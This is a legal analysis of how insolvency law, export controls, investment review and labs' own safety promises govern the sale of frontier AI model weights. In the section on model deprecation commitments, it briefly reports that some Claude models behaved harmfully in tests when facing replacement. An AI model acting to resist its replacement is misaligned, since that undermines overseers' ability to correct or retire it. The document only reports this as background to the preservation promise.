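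### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the equipment that holds them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

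A lab that sells its model during an insolvency remains responsible for what it did as provider. If the buyer takes over the company by purchasing its shares, the provider does not change. Selling the weights alone raises harder questions:

- **The model has never been available in the EU.** Giving a copy to an EU buyer could itself place the model on the market, because the Act's preamble accepts that providers can supply models as downloads or physical copies. An American lab could become an EU provider through its own liquidation sale.
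- **The buyer offers the model to EU customers under its own name.** It did not develop the model or commission anyone to develop it, so the definition fits badly. For high-risk AI systems, Article 25 expressly makes a company the provider if it puts its name on someone else's system. There is no matching rule for models.
- **The buyer modifies the model.** Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, it generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the buyer would have to use more than 10²⁶.

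If a buyer markets the model, the Commission would have good reason to treat the buyer as its provider, because otherwise a powerful model's only provider might be an empty company in liquidation. A buyer that lightly fine-tuned the model could still plausibly argue that it was not the provider. A buyer that built the model into a product would at least be the provider of that AI system, but the Act regulates most AI systems less strictly than models with systemic risk.

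### Securing weights under the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to protect a model against theft and unauthorised release, including by their own staff, until they have securely deleted the weights or made them publicly available for download. The commitment has no exception for insolvency, so a signatory that closed its service but kept the weights would still have to protect them.

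The Code's security commitment does not itself forbid publishing the weights, and publishing them ends the duty to secure them. Other parts of the Code, however, require signatories to decide first that the systemic risks are acceptable. The security commitment also excludes models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, an old model could fall outside the commitment before it is sold.

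The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Buying a signatory's model would not make the buyer a signatory. If the buyer counted as a provider, it would still have the Act's general duty to keep the model secure, but it could meet that duty without following the Code.

### The American export rule on weights

Export controls are better suited to following a model from one owner to the next. They can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad, and again when a foreign buyer sends it to another country. Under a "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to it inside the United States can also count as an export.

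In January 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, says the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it did not control open weights, or closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

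The department never enforced the control on weights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations, however, so companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it.

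In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued another rule. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes measures on chips and servers and does not mention weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for data centres that serve Chinese companies and gives 19 November as the rule's effective date. Commerce has formally repealed the 2025 rule, according to an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

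A lab selling its weights no longer needs a special licence to export advanced models, but it must still comply with the ordinary export rules on embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and military uses. These rules apply to any exporter, including an insolvency office-holder. A foreign buyer may also need permission to pass the model on.

American export regulations are much less useful against publication, because they generally do not cover technology that its owner has made public without restrictions. A domestic buyer that intended to publish a model could take delivery without exporting anything.

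### The order that took Fable offline

The government can also impose controls on one company by letter, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when the company was solvent. The order was not public (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), but Anthropic described it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A government official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

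The letter suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said other companies' public models could find the same software flaws.

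According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technology. It also relied on a regulation that lets it tell a particular person that an export needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

On 26 June the Trump administration let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that neither model needed an export licence any longer. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, among other things. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable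 worldwide.

Mayer Brown doubts that the department had all the power it claimed. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that existing law did not allow it. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing in part that the order went beyond the law.

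Those objections would help a lab less if it sold its weights to a foreign company, because the buyer would receive the files. That looks much more like an ordinary export than a customer's use of a chatbot does. The lab could still object that the department had never shown why a model counts as controlled technology.

An order like this would immediately stop foreign bidders in an insolvency sale from inspecting the model without a licence, and stop foreign engineers on the lab's security team from working on it. If the lab had to shut the model down, as Anthropic did, the estate would also lose the model's income. At $10 million a day, an 18-day shutdown would cost the estate $180 million.

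The office-holder would have to obey the letter because it would bind the company. The letter is less certain to bind an American company that bought the weights, since the department had addressed it to someone else. The sale might not need a licence either, if the buyer kept the files in the United States and gave only Americans access. But the department could send the buyer its own letter on the day the sale closed.

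### Foreign buyers and American review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or reverse one that has already closed. In 2018 Congress specified that CFIUS can review deals that arise from a bankruptcy or another default on debt. A foreign lender that takes control of a lab after a default could therefore need clearance.

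Conditions on a sale can be as useful as a ban. CFIUS could require a foreign buyer to keep the weights in the United States, limit access to approved staff and pay for an independent monitor. These conditions would still apply after the insolvency ended, and the government could penalise the buyer for breaking them.

Two earlier bankruptcies show how such a review can affect a sale. In 2003, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong withdrew from a joint bid for Global Crossing, a telecoms company in Chapter 11, after American officials raised security concerns. Its Singaporean partner went ahead alone and accepted security conditions. A123 Systems, a bankrupt battery maker, split its business between two buyers. The Chinese-owned company Wanxiang bought most of it for about $257 million, with CFIUS's approval, and an American company bought the part that did military work. A lab could similarly split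 its assets, selling its most dangerous model to a domestic buyer and its consumer business to a foreign one.

CFIUS has no power over a sale to a purely American buyer, even a careless one. It may also be unable to review a sale of weights alone, because it covers acquisitions of a "U.S. business" or certain investments in one. Weights sold without staff, customers or other operations might not count as a business. In that case, export controls would be the main protection.

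Notifying CFIUS is usually voluntary, but it is mandatory for some deals involving technology that would need an export licence. Withdrawing the licence requirement for weights therefore also removed one reason a foreign buyer might have to notify. A careful buyer would probably notify anyway, since the government could otherwise undo the purchase later.

### British review

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers sales of weights more clearly. It lets the government review acquisitions of control over assets as well as companies. Section 7 counts information with economic value as an asset, and gives trade secrets, databases, algorithms and software as examples. The Act should therefore cover weights despite doubts about whether English law treats them as property.

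The Act also applies to buyers of any nationality, so the government could intervene if a British company with poor security bought the weights. It can block the deal, reverse it or impose conditions on how the buyer uses the asset. The Act covers licences as well as sales, and in 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

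Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain sensitive work in any of 17 sectors. AI is one of these sectors, but only AI used for cyber security, advanced robotics, or identifying or tracking things is covered. A frontier lab whose models find software flaws would probably be covered. A deal that requires notification is legally void if the buyer completes it without approval.

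A buyer that purchases only assets does not have to notify the UK government. The government can call in the purchase for review up to five years after it happens, provided it acts within six months of learning about it. The buyer could therefore copy or publish the weights before anyone objects. An English administrator could reduce this risk by making government approval a condition of the sale. The first stage of review takes up to 30 working days.

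Appointing an administrator does not need approval because, under Schedule 1, rights that an administrator or creditors exercise while a company is in administration do not count. That wording does not mention liquidators, but in July 2025 the government said it planned to exempt the appointment of liquidators, official receivers and special administrators from compulsory notification. None of these exemptions covers the eventual sale to a buyer.

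### Who each law binds

| Law | Before the sale | After the sale | Limits release, or only requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The lab, and through it the office-holder; most duties depend on revenue | The buyer only if it is itself a frontier developer | Mainly disclosure; a large developer must also follow its own framework, which it can change |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, except that an owner who operates the model may also face a penalty for having no disclosure statement | As in California |
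| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in California | As in New York | As in California, plus an annual audit |
| EU AI Act | The lab, if it has placed the model on the EU market | Unclear for a buyer that only rebrands the model; a buyer that retrains it heavily becomes a provider | Both: the provider must reduce risks and secure the weights, and the Commission can seek a restriction or recall |
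| EU Code of Practice | A lab that has signed | The buyer only if it has signed too | Requires security until deletion or publication |
| U.S. export controls | Anyone exporting the weights, including the office-holder | Any later exporter, including a foreign buyer | Limits some foreign transfers, but generally not publication |
| CFIUS review | The parties to a foreign acquisition of an American business | A foreign buyer, if CFIUS imposed conditions | Can limit release through conditions, or block the sale |
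| UK National Security and Investment Act | The parties to a sale of a company or asset with a sufficient link to Britain | Any buyer, British or foreign, if the government imposed conditions | Can limit release through conditions, or block the sale |

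## Do a lab's own safety promises and governance bodies survive insolvency?

If no statute restricts a sale, the only limits are those the lab accepted itself. It may have published a safety policy, signed contracts, or given some control to a body that exists to protect its mission. An insolvency office-holder can override most of these limits. Whether one survives depends on whether someone outside the lab has a right to enforce it, and whether they can use that right against a buyer who never agreed to the limit.

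### Published safety policies

Anthropic has two safety documents with different legal force. California's SB 53 requires it to follow the first, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic calls the second, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "our voluntary safety policy" and says it may go beyond what regulators require. An insolvency office-holder who dropped the voluntary policy would break no statute, even if that policy contained the stricter promises.

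A promise to the public can sometimes be a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), a company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy as directed, and the English Court of Appeal made it pay a woman who did. Unlike that advertisement, a safety policy doesn't require readers to do anything in exchange for the promise. American courts may also enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on. A business that chose a lab because of its safety policy could try this argument, but it would have to show that it had lost money itself, and it would normally collect as an ordinary creditor.

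Shareholders who relied on the promises would do worse. They would probably receive nothing, because section 510(b) of the Bankruptcy Code ranks claims for damages from buying a company's shares behind its ordinary debts.

A pledge to pause development is also weaker if it depends on competitors doing the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as committing it to admit outside evaluators but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Even an unconditional pledge to stop training would not prevent an office-holder from selling a finished model to a company that plans to keep training it.

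### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, can act against deceptive business practices. It has long considered it deceptive for a company to break a published privacy promise. The automatic stay would not prevent an FTC case, because such cases fall under the stay's police-power exception.

This law is harder to apply to a promise about model weights. The FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. People who hand over personal data have an obvious interest in who receives it. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may not care whether the lab later publishes the weights, and most of the danger falls on people who were never customers. The FTC would have a better case if banks or government departments had chosen the service because the lab promised to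 keep its weights secret. It would also need a definite promise, such as "we will never publish this model", rather than a general statement about taking security seriously.

If the FTC won a deception case against a lab, it would usually obtain an order about future conduct, since it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. FTC orders often cover a company's successors and require the company to report a bankruptcy filing within 14 days. A lab already under such an order would enter insolvency with a legal duty instead of a voluntary promise.

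The Bankruptcy Code protects one kind of published promise. Section 363(b)(1) limits a trustee's power to sell personal information if the company had told individuals it would not transfer that information. Baker Donelson traces this rule to the FTC's position on Toysmart, a failed toy retailer. No similar rule covers safety policies, and creditors would argue that Congress knew how to protect published promises and chose to protect only this kind.

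### The promise to preserve old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeated this promise in the constitution for its Claude models.

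Anthropic gave several reasons for its model deprecation commitments. Some Claude models had behaved harmfully in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The company also thought models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

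A company continues to exist after it becomes insolvent. A Delaware corporation survives a Chapter 7 case as an empty shell until it dissolves under state law, and an English company exists until the registrar removes it from the register. Read literally, Anthropic's promise to preserve a model would therefore last throughout a sale of the weights. But a buyer will often want the only copy. If the office-holder deleted Anthropic's copies after the sale, Anthropic would no longer be preserving the model, and the buyer would have made no promise to do so.

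Probably nobody could sue a lab for breaking a promise to preserve model weights. The models have no legal standing, and users who miss an old model have no contract that entitles them to it. Storage costs would be a weak excuse for breaking the promise. In the essay *Model weight preservation*, three AI models each put the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year, though guarding the copy would cost far more.

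The promise to preserve weights can also conflict with safety. *Model weight preservation* quotes Olle Häggström's example of a lab that discovers, after release, that its model can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights would leave them open to theft, and Häggström thinks the lab should then break its promise. *Model weight preservation* calls this argument fairly compelling and suggests adding safety exceptions. Insolvency makes the problem worse because the lab has less money to protect the weights. The promise also forbids deleting a dangerous model that has no lawful buyer, even though deletion may be the safest choice.

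### Breaking contracts in America

An American office-holder can use section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code to reject a contract that both sides still have to perform in some important way. Courts usually allow this if the office-holder makes a reasonable business judgement that rejection will help the estate. The Code treats rejection as a breach just before the bankruptcy filing, so the other party has only a provable claim, even if the rejection comes months later.

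*Tempnology* established that rejecting a contract does not take back rights the company has already granted. The licensee in that case could keep using a bankrupt clothing maker's trademarks. A customer that was promised secrecy gains little from this rule, because secrecy depends on the lab continuing to provide it.

Suppose the lab with $2.0 billion in assets, a $1.5 billion secured loan and $3.0 billion of unsecured debts had promised a drug company not to publish a model. Publication would help the drug company's rivals and cost the company $80 million. One bidder wants to publish the weights and offers $400 million more than any bidder who would keep them secret.

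| | Keep the promise | Break it |
|---|---|---|
| Left after paying the secured lender | $500 million | $900 million |
| Unsecured claims | $3.0 billion | $3.08 billion |
| Payment per dollar of claims | 16.7 cents | 29.2 cents |
| Drug company receives for its loss | No loss | $23 million |
| Other unsecured creditors receive | $500 million | $877 million |

The other creditors would gain even if they had to pay the drug company its full $80 million. A right to damages would therefore discourage this sale only if the customer's loss approached the extra $400 million. Harm to the public does not add to the damages, because the public has no contract with the lab.

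### Breaking contracts in England

English administrators have no formal power to reject contracts, but they can let the insolvent company break them. In *BLV Realty v Batten* (2009), administrators stopped using the firm managing a building project. The firm complained of unfair harm, and the High Court held that administrators could choose which contracts to perform if their choice served the creditors as a whole.

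Receivers have similar freedom. In *Airlines Airspares v Handley Page* (1970), the receiver of an aircraft maker moved the viable part of its business to a new company but left behind the maker's agreement to pay commission on each aircraft of a certain type it sold. The court refused to stop him.

A promise not to do something is a little stronger. Since *Doherty v Allman* (1878), English courts have normally been willing to stop someone from breaking such a promise, if it is express, without asking whether damages would be enough. A customer could therefore seek an injunction to enforce a promise not to publish the weights, but would first need permission from the administrator or the court, because administration suspends most legal proceedings. An order against the lab might have little effect once somebody else had bought the weights.

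### When a buyer must keep the seller's promises

A company that buys assets does not normally take on the seller's debts or contracts. American courts make exceptions, known as successor liability. The usual ones apply when the buyer agrees to take on the debts, the deal amounts to a merger, the buyer merely continues the old company, or the sale is fraudulent. An investment fund that bought all a lab's assets, kept its managers and gave its old shareholders a stake might fall under one of these exceptions.

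Bankruptcy sales are supposed to remove this risk. Section 363(f), also in the U.S. Code, lets a trustee sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property" if at least one of five conditions applies:

1. Law outside bankruptcy permits a sale free of the interest.
2. The holder of the interest consents.
3. The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property.
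4. There is a genuine dispute about the interest.
5. A court could make the holder accept money instead.

The Code does not define "interest", so courts have decided its meaning case by case, as Law360's *'Free And Clear' Means Free And Clear* (2013) explains. Many have read it broadly. In *Trans World Airlines* (2003), American Airlines had bought most of TWA's assets. Former TWA flight attendants held travel vouchers from the settlement of a sex-discrimination case, and other employees had unresolved discrimination claims. The Third Circuit held that both the vouchers and the claims were interests connected to TWA's assets, and that American had bought the assets free of them. The fifth condition applied because the employees could have accepted money.

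In *Motors Liquidation* (2016), the Second Circuit also took a broad view of which claims a bankruptcy sale can remove, but it set limits. General Motors had sold its main business to a new company in 2009 without telling customers about a dangerous defect in its ignition switches. The court held that a sale could remove claims connected with the old company's ownership of the assets, but not the claims of car owners who had received no proper notice and had lost a chance to object. The sale also did not protect the new company from claims over its own conduct. A lab that hid a safety agreement from the court could therefore leave its buyer open to a claim. Even a sale with proper notice would not protect the buyer from liability for what it later did with the weights.

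People with a real interest can also lose it by staying silent. In *Precision Indus v Qualitech Steel* (2003), a supplier had leased a warehouse site from a steel company. The supplier knew that the company was selling its property free and clear but did not object, and the Seventh Circuit held that the sale had ended the supplier's right to occupy the warehouse. The supplier could have asked for protection under section 363(e), which would have required the court to prohibit the sale or attach conditions as necessary to protect its interest.

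A customer whose contract bars publication of the weights could try to use section 363(e) in the same way. It would argue that its right is an interest in the weights, that no payment can undo publication, and that the court should make the buyer accept the ban. The buyer's best reply is section 363(f)(1), which lets a trustee sell free of the promise if an ordinary sale outside bankruptcy would have freed the buyer from it.

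### Why land is different

Some promises about land do bind later owners. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), a trustee wanted to sell a plot free of a covenant that allowed only houses there. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the neighbours because Indiana courts enforced such covenants by ordering the owner to obey them, so the neighbours did not have to accept money instead.

A court might find the neighbours' position similar to that of a customer trying to stop publication, since money is a poor remedy in both cases. But the court would first have to recognise the promise as attached to the property, and even promises about land can fail that test. In *Sabine Oil & Gas* (2016), Sabine had agreed to send its gas through particular pipelines. The agreements were written to run with the land, but a New York bankruptcy court found that they did not meet the requirements of Texas property law, so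 Sabine could reject them.

Covenants on land also burden later owners less than similar promises about files would. A buyer can look them up in a public register and easily find the neighbours who benefit. Nobody keeps such a register for model weights. If promises about files bound everyone who received a copy, a company might unknowingly break a promise that an earlier owner had made to a stranger.

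### Promises about goods and information

English judges have sometimes made buyers respect an earlier owner's promises about goods. *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858) was a dispute between a merchant who had hired a ship and a lender who held a mortgage over it. One judge said that a person who acquires property knowing of a contract about its use may not use it inconsistently with that contract if this would materially harm the other party. The merchant still lost at the final hearing, because the shipowner had been too short of money to complete the voyage, whatever the lender did.

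In 1926 the Privy Council relied on the same principle to make a ship's buyer honour an earlier hire agreement. A High Court judge refused to follow that decision in 1958, and later judges have tended to treat the principle as part of the law against knowingly causing a breach of contract. Under that law, a buyer who knew of a ban on publishing weights and persuaded the administrator to ignore it might have to compensate the customer, but a buyer who learned of the ban only after the sale would be unlikely to.

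American courts are more suspicious of restrictions that follow goods from owner to owner. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression bought empties from those customers and refilled them. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to stop this, because its patent rights in each cartridge ended with the sale. Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breaking their promise. The Court worried that letting patent restrictions follow goods would obstruct ordinary trade, for example by exposing a garage to patent claims over parts in the cars it repaired.

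Lexmark's problem came from selling the cartridges outright. A developer that only licenses its weights, and keeps them secret, can still use trade-secret law against a later recipient who knew or should have known of a breach of confidence. The result therefore depends on whose secret the weights are:

| Source of the ban on publication | Must the buyer obey it? |
|---|---|
| A licence from another developer whose secret model the lab customised | Yes, because the lab cannot sell wider rights than it had |
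| A customer's contract that the buyer takes over | Yes, because it must take the duties together with the income |
| A customer's contract that the office-holder rejects or breaks | Usually not, though an English buyer may have to pay damages if it knowingly caused the breach |
| The lab's published policy | No |
| A Chapter 11 plan under which the buyer acquires the weights | Yes, because section 1141(a) binds anyone acquiring property under the plan |

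The drug company's best protection may therefore be the money it pays the lab. If it pays $100 million a year and the buyer wants that income, the buyer has to accept the whole contract, including the ban on publication.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some labs have tried to protect their safety commitments by changing who controls the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic wanted a structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors profit. It gave special Class T shares to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says these shares generally let the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The shares carry no right to money and no vote on most other matters.

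If Anthropic entered Chapter 11, the trust would not have to file, and it could probably keep electing directors. In *Johns-Manville* (1986), the Second Circuit held that shareholders of a company in Chapter 11 can usually still call a meeting to replace the board, unless doing so would be a clear abuse. The court suggested that shareholders of an insolvent company could lose this right, because they may have nothing left to protect. The trust could reply that its shares never had any financial value, so insolvency did not change its interest in the company.

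Its directors would still owe duties to creditors and have limited time to find a solution those creditors could accept. Only the company can propose a Chapter 11 plan for the first 120 days, a period that can be extended to at most 18 months. After that, creditors can propose a plan that cancels the Class T shares.

Creditors might be able to remove the trust even sooner. If a class of unsecured creditors rejects a plan and won't be paid in full, shareholders generally cannot keep any property on account of their shares. In *Norwest Bank v. Ahlers* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an ownership stake in an insolvent farm was property because control has value. Creditors could argue that the trust's power to choose most of Anthropic's directors is valuable in the same way.

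The trust would have one argument from the Bankruptcy Code. Section 1123(a)(7) requires a plan to choose directors in a way that is consistent with public policy and with the interests of creditors and shareholders. A judge could consider the trust's purpose when assessing public policy, but would have little reason to impose the trust on creditors who wanted a conventional board.

Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers might have enough votes to block any plan that kept the trust. A class of creditors accepts a plan only if its supporters hold at least two-thirds of the debt owed to voting creditors and make up more than half of those creditors by number. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash on hand. If Anthropic broke a tenth of those commitments, suppliers could claim up to $80 billion, less whatever they earned by renting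 the equipment to someone else.

A lender could also make removing the trust a condition of a rescue loan before any bankruptcy filing. Fortune (2026) reports that a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement and calls this an important difference from OpenAI's structure. Mowshowitz reads the later share-sale filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Outsiders could not easily defend the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough stakes, can enforce the trust agreement. In an insolvency, an office-holder working for creditors would control the company's right to enforce the agreement, and shareholders who expected to lose everything would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

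### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the group's restructuring in exchange for commitments about that control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation therefore has a public official who can hold it to its mission.

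The California Attorney General (2025) published the more detailed agreement:

- The Foundation appoints and can remove the business's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N.
- The business needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or carry out certain transactions that the company's charter treats as a liquidation.
- On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
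- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, under a contract that gives it an effective right of approval.

The agreement with California has no clause on insolvency, and the non-profit Foundation, not the business, signed it. If only the business failed, the Foundation would still have to obey the agreement, but a trustee running the business could argue that the business had never promised California anything.

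In Chapter 11, directors chosen by the Foundation could refuse to propose a dangerous sale. Like Anthropic's directors, they could keep others from proposing a plan only until the company's exclusive right to propose one expired. If a trustee replaced them, the Foundation would lose most of its influence over the weights. Bankruptcy courts generally approve sales without the shareholder votes that state law would otherwise require, so the Foundation probably couldn't use its shareholder veto to block a sale. The trustee could also try to reject the contract that gives the safety committee its power. The Foundation could claim damages, but it would struggle to put a price on losing the ability to halt a release.

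Another contract might be more useful. It requires the business to give the Foundation free access to research, intellectual property and models, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If part of that contract counts as a licence, the Foundation could use section 365(n) to keep the licensed rights even if the trustee rejects the contract. It could then keep studying a model for safety, but could not stop the trustee from selling another copy.

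The attorneys general might also get no advance notice of a sale of model weights. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the business, a change of mission, a weakening of its own Class N rights or a move out of the state. The list does not include a sale of material assets, so the Foundation could approve a sale of one model's weights without notifying California, unless the sale also changed who controlled the business. Delaware's published conditions require advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might not cover such a sale either.

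Critics doubt the Foundation's independence even while the business is solvent. One of them, Weissman, calls its control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). One of Fortune's interviewees expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a share sale difficult. A company close to insolvency would have an even stronger reason to ask, and could argue that a trustee would otherwise sell it. California would still have to agree, because neither party can terminate the California agreement alone.

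### If the non-profit itself fails

The Bankruptcy Code gives non-profits several protections that commercial companies do not have. Creditors cannot force one into bankruptcy, under section 303(a), and section 1112(c) prevents a court from converting its Chapter 11 case into a Chapter 7 liquidation unless it asks for this. American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Price of Puppies* lists both rules, along with three limits on transferring a non-profit's property:

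| Section | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 363(d)(1) | A sale by a non-profit corporation or trust must follow the ordinary law on transfers by such bodies |
| 541(f) | A tax-exempt charity can transfer property to an entity that is not one only on the conditions that would apply outside bankruptcy |
| 1129(a)(16) | Transfers under a Chapter 11 plan must also follow the ordinary law for non-profits |

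If the Foundation became insolvent, these rules would help the attorneys general oppose a sale of its Class N shares to a buyer with no interest in the mission. They would not protect weights that the business owns, because the business is a commercial company. For the rules to cover a model, a non-profit would have to own the model directly.

### Directors of public benefit companies

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider more than profit. Few people can enforce that duty. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's stated purpose would benefit them. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors balanced the different interests. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

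The duty does protect directors who want to act safely. Delaware law upholds a balancing decision if it was informed and disinterested, and was not one that every sensible person would reject. If directors turned down a high offer for a dangerous model a month before the company filed for bankruptcy, a trustee would take over the company's right to sue them, but they would have a good defence.

English law has no exact equivalent of a public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary English company must promote its success. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the Supreme Court held that they must also consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or close to it. They must give those interests more weight as the company's finances get worse.

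Control would pass to different people under each procedure:

| | Debtor in possession | American trustee | English administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Can probably elect most of the board until a plan cancels its shares | Can elect directors, but they no longer run the company | Can elect directors if the company's rules allow, but the administrator can remove them |
| OpenAI Foundation | Can appoint the board until a plan cancels its shares | Loses its veto in practice, and the trustee can try to reject its contracts | Has the same problem as the trust, and the administrator can break its contracts |
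| Public benefit directors | Stay in charge but must protect the estate | Hand over control | Need the administrator's consent to use management powers |

Both American groups have Delaware parent companies, so an English administrator would normally control only a British subsidiary. The last column would apply fully to a lab that copied one of these structures in an English company.

### The case that promises do bind

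A supporter of enforcing the lab's safety promises could argue from the rule that the estate gets no more rights than the lab had. According to the congressional notes in the U.S. Code (2011), if an interest was limited in the company's hands, "it is equally limited in the hands of the estate". Section 541(d) applies this idea to trusts, so if a company holds property for someone else, the estate gets the legal title but not the benefit.

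If a lab had repeatedly said that it held its most dangerous model for humanity and would never sell it, and a court found that this created a charitable trust, creditors could not take the value of the weights. But the lab would have to have meant to give up that value, and its conduct would usually suggest otherwise, for example if it earned money from the model, borrowed against it and told investors about its commercial potential. Calling the promise a restriction on transfer would not keep the weights out of the bankruptcy estate, because section 541(c)(1) brings property into the estate despite such restrictions. The exception in section 541(c)(2) protects only a company's beneficial interest in somebody else's trust.

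Another argument is that some promises are not debts. The clean-up order in *Apex Oil* survived bankruptcy because the government could not demand money instead, and a private right to an injunction can survive for the same reason. In *Udell* (1994), the Seventh Circuit held that a carpet seller's former employer could still enforce his promise not to compete, because damages were not an alternative to the injunction. The harm from publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to compensate with money as the harm from broken non-compete promises. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, was less favorable to this argument in *Continental Airlines* (1997), where it held that pilots' right to a place on a merged seniority list was a claim because money could replace it.

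Even the *Udell* argument helps only someone with a right to an injunction. The drug company in the earlier example might have that right, but someone who had only read a published safety policy would not. The company would also have to get the injunction before the sale, because an injunction against the lab would not ordinarily bind an independent buyer.

In England, a supporter of the lab's safety promises could rely on the principle from *Ex parte James* (1874) that a court can stop its own officers, including administrators, from using a legal right unfairly. The Court of Appeal held in *Lehman Brothers Australia v MacNamara* (2020) that the test is whether a right-thinking person would consider the conduct unfair. Selling a dangerous model to a careless buyer might count as unfair if the lab had told the public it would never do so. But courts have mostly used the principle to make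 office-holders return money or correct mistakes that would give creditors an undeserved gain. A judge would probably hesitate to use it to take value from creditors for the benefit of people with no claim.

Holding an insolvent lab to its purpose and safety policies is also arguably fair to creditors, because anyone who lends to a public benefit company can read them first, as Redwater's bank could read Alberta's rules on oil wells. A lender that charged for the risk would have no good reason to complain when the lab kept its word. But the same lender can see how easily the company may change a voluntary policy. Anthropic describes its own as reflecting its view of best practice "as the AI landscape evolves". An office-holder who rewrote the policy before a sale would be using the freedom the lab had kept to change it.

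## How have courts handled sales of personal data and AI models by bankrupt companies?

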